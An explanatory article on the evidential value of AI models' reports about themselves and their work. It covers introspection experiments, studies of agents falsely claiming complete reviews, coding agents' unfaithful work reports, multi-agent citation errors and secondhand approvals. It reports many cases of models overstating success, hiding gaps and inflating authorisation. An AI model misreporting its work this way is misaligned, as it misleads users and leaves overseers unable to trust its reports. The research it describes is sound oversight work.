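When Šekrst asked the model to write diary entries as itself, 24 of the 25 entries described a human life, with walks by a river and waking to birdsong. Removing the invisible markers that signal the assistant's turn raised the share of answers in which the model claimed an inner life from 8.0% to 32.4%, across ten direct questions on the subject.

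These results show that the wording affects the answer, but they don't rule out an effect from an inner state. People learn to talk about their feelings from other people, and their reports are still evidence because researchers can show independently that the reports vary with things like the strength of a stimulus. Šekrst therefore concludes that the condition has not been met, but does not say that the models have no such states. By that standard, a developer who quotes a trained denial as reassurance has no better evidence than a user who quotes "Yes, I am conscious" as proof.

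The models had at most 1.4 billion weights, so the figures are weak evidence about a current assistant. Šekrst also points out that an experiment on models this small could fail because they lack an ability that larger ones have.

Some experiments on larger models have come closer to passing the test, which requires identifying the state independently of the model's statements about it. A researcher who finds a pattern in the activations that separates "I am conscious" from "I am not", strengthens it, and watches the answers change has only found what produces the words. Šekrst's example of a partial success is a 2025 experiment by Lindsey, who inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's activations and checked whether the model's report about itself reflected it. In Claude Opus models, it did so about 20% of the time under favourable conditions, with almost no false alarms.

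A result like that makes a positive report strong evidence and a negative one very weak evidence. If the model mentions an inserted concept 20% of the time and almost never mentions one that isn't there, its silence is about 80% as likely when a concept is present as when none is. An overseer who asks such a model whether anything unusual is happening inside it therefore learns almost nothing from a "no".

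### "I read every file"

The same test is much easier to apply to actions, because software can record whether the model did what it describes. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as checking a set of mathematical proofs or auditing a billing service's code. All the files in a job fitted into each model's prompt, and the instructions asked the model to describe how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as read if the model, or another agent working for it, had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file.

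By that generous standard, the models skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A separate model then compared each report with the list of files the reporting model had and hadn't opened. The table gives the percentage of all runs.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed to be complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
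| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |

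These figures show that a model's claim of completeness was at best weak evidence that its review was complete. Models made the claim in 409 incomplete reviews. Even if they also made it in all 366 complete reviews, only 47% of the claims would have been true. Models made the claim in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, so its likelihood ratio was at most 1.9. An overseer who watched only for false statements would still miss gaps, because Grok 4.6 seldom made a false statement but usually didn't mention the gap.

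Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58.2% of them, against 32.4% for reviews that did open every file. The false claim did not cause the misses, since reviews that disclosed a gap missed the most, at 76.8%. But those reviews at least let the reader know that defects might remain.

There were only five jobs, all deliberately demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates would probably be lower for short tasks. There are also now successors to the Claude and GPT models tested.

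Training may explain why models claim work they haven't done. OpenAI traced false claims by its older model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. According to Smyth and colleagues, the later GPT-5.6 models still described 48.4% of their incomplete reviews as complete. The researchers also suggest that the training tasks may have been easy enough that a model always did the work it reported, in which case nothing in training would have separated doing the work from reporting it. They tested neither explanation.

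Developers now look for this behaviour themselves and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the faults it found in coding work. In a 2026 card covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that this model is less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim that it has completed a task. This comparison doesn't show how often the model still makes such claims.

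### Real work, wrongly described

Outside tests, most false reports seem to come from agents that did much of what they were asked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports sampled from conversations between software developers and coding agents. Of these, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support, and 100 contained more than one.

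To find out what kinds of false claim agents make, the researchers also collected 339 that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. Four of their cases show how such a claim can stand next to genuine work:

| The agent reported | The records showed |
|---|---|
| The number of pending to-do files had gone from 6 to 14 | Six old files and four new ones, which makes ten |
| A code check was "all clean" | The agent had filtered the check's output down to a summary line, which can also appear when there are errors |
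| The new version was "deployed and healthy" | The healthy result belonged to an older version |
| A plug-in "should start normally" | It had started in a test with a stand-in for the real program, and with the real one it hung |

The second case shows a limit of records. If an agent discards part of a tool's output before anyone saves it, the log will show no error. In the third case, the log held a good result, but for the wrong version, much as a citation can lead to a real page that doesn't support the sentence citing it.

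Overstated success made up 69.3% of the 339 claims. Only three claims (0.9%) named the wrong source for a piece of information, and another 25 credited work or results to the wrong object or version. The figure for wrong sources may be too low, because the collection contains only claims that a user noticed. A user notices when a program still crashes, but has much less reason to notice that information came from a different file than the agent said.

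Challenging a claim led, on average, to 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded work by the agent, although half the cases took less than 5.6 minutes.

A second model can do much of the checking if it has the log. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the log of the work it described. The model caught 59.7% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 78.8% of its flags were correct. When told which kinds of mismatch to look for, it caught 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. Part of the gain may come from teaching the model the researchers' own idea of an unfaithful claim, since they also labelled the test reports. Some of its false alarms came from a strict standard of evidence. For example, it flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards,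 though the command normally creates it.

### From the notes to the report

An agent that delegates part of its work has to describe things it never saw. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models, requiring the use of helpers in some reviews and forbidding it in others. With helpers, the models were more likely to open every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report failed to disclose this in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model. In the Opus 5 system card, which the researchers quote, Anthropic admits that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them."

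*Who is the Agent to Blame?* follows claims through three research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, an agent called the orchestrator assembles the final report from the other agents' condensed findings. The study compares each sampled sentence with the material available to the agent that wrote it. An agent makes a mistake if its material doesn't support the sentence, if the supporting material has no citation, or if the agent leaves out a citation the sentence needs. Accurately repeating another agent's error doesn't count as a mistake. The table shows the percentage of sampled sentences or passages with a mistake.

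| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a passage from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Summarising search results | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Writing notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Writing chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Assembling the report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents that worked from a single page did best. Each summary in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit covers one page, while those in AI-Q cover everything a search returned. The model also mattered. TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout, and its orchestrator often attributed invented statistics to its sources.

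The cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's final reports. The simple formula for human retelling would give only 8% (0.38 × 0.292 × 0.691), assuming that every sentence passed through a summary, a note and the final assembly, and that mistakes were independent and permanent. In AI-Q, the orchestrator uses only some of the notes, and many of the mistakes are missing citations, which a later agent may be able to supply.

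The study also traces faulty sentences in the final reports back to the agent responsible, and attributes 84.7% of them to AI-Q's orchestrator. Yet in the first table, the agents that write the notes are wrong more than twice as often as the orchestrator. The tracing method probably explains some of this discrepancy, because it works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent it finds at fault. If a note-writer invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops a citation from the same sentence, only the orchestrator is counted as at fault.

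About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were statements that the responsible agent's material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. MS-Agent sometimes cited the number of one of its own internal notes instead of a web page. In another chain, the searching agent made up a claim and the next two agents passed it on accurately. Checking the orchestrator against its notes would have found nothing wrong, so catching an error like that requires going back to the web page.

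Two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to help. One gave the orchestrator passages copied from the cited pages instead of the notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. With either change, the share of sentences with adequate support rose from 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors are three to four points, so chance could account for some of the increase. The first change is still sensible because it removes a step between the cited pages and the orchestrator.

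In a human check, the method matched the annotators' verdict on 76% of 50 sentences. That is accurate enough to compare agents whose error rates differ as much as these do, but not to determine who was at fault for a particular sentence.

### Approvals that arrive secondhand

Agents pass on permissions as well as findings. Suppose the email agent tells a purchasing agent that the manager has approved an order for 200 cylinders. The purchasing agent then has the email agent's report of the manager's approval, not the approval itself.

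The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, distinguishes an approval from a report of one. If an agent without the authority to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone gave the approval. Authority can't grow as it passes down a chain of agents, and Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially when the action would be harmful or impossible to undo.

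OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, bases its rule on the text instead of the approval. In its 2025 versions, quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default. If a web page contains the sentence "Order 200 cylinders", the model should treat it as information about the page. A user can give such text authority, for example by asking the model to follow the instructions in an attached file.

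The two rules overlap but cover different questions. The Model Spec's rule keeps a model from obeying the email agent's output as if it were an order. It doesn't by itself settle whether the model should believe that the manager said yes. The constitution's rule covers that second question and calls for the kind of checking a careful person would do before acting on hearsay.

A model may not follow a written rule, and it may not act on a claim's origin even when it can identify it. Anthropic's card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The company's monitoring also caught rare cases in which the model was itself an unreliable secondhand source, overstating what a user had authorised, much as people tend to strengthen a claim when they misquote it.

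The purchasing agent would have better evidence if the software attached the manager's own message to the request. The agent might then find that the manager had approved 20 cylinders.
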